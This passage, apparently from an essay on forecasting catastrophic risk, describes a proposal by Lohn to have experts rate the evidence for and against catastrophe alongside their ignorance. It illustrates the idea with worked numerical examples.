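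Lohn proposes that policymakers keep asking experts for a probability, but also ask how strong the evidence is for a catastrophe and how strong it is against one. The two strengths and the expert's ignorance add up to 1. The probability is the strength of the evidence for a catastrophe divided by the sum of the two strengths. An expert who gives a 25% risk might have evidence of 0.25 for and 0.75 against, with no ignorance. Another who gives the same risk might have evidence of 0.001 for and 0.003 against, and be almost completely ignorant.

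This could change how we interpret the disagreement between sceptics and concerned people. Both groups might rate the evidence for catastrophe at 0.0005. If the sceptics rated the evidence against it at 0.4995 and the concerned group rated it at 0.0015, their probabilities of catastrophe would be 0.1% and 25%. They would disagree only about how much evidence there is against catastrophe. Nobody has asked either group to rate the evidence this way, so this is only a possibility.

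Probabilities that rest on so little evidence can change a lot when the evidence changes slightly. If the almost completely ignorant expert raised the evidence for a catastrophe from 0.001 to 0.002, the probability would rise from 25% to 40%. The combined result also depends on the method. For the experts who said 15% and 20%, Lohn shows that one standard rule leaves no ignorance, while another turns their disagreement into ignorance of 0.29. Lohn accepts that this is a serious shortcoming, and that experts may be less practised at rating evidence than at giving probabilities.

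The extra questions could still help with the main problem in adjusting for control beliefs: an analyst can't tell a belief based on evidence from a hunch. Bruno gives a strong political response a 20% chance. If he has studied dozens of treaties, he might rate the evidence at 0.2 for and 0.8 against. If he just tends to expect little of governments, an honest answer might be 0.02 for and 0.08 against, with 0.9 for ignorance. An analyst could then give his estimate less weight in the second case without discarding what he knows in the first. But Bruno would have to recognise which case is his, and that is hard because people who have always doubted governments can usually think of plenty of evidence for their view.
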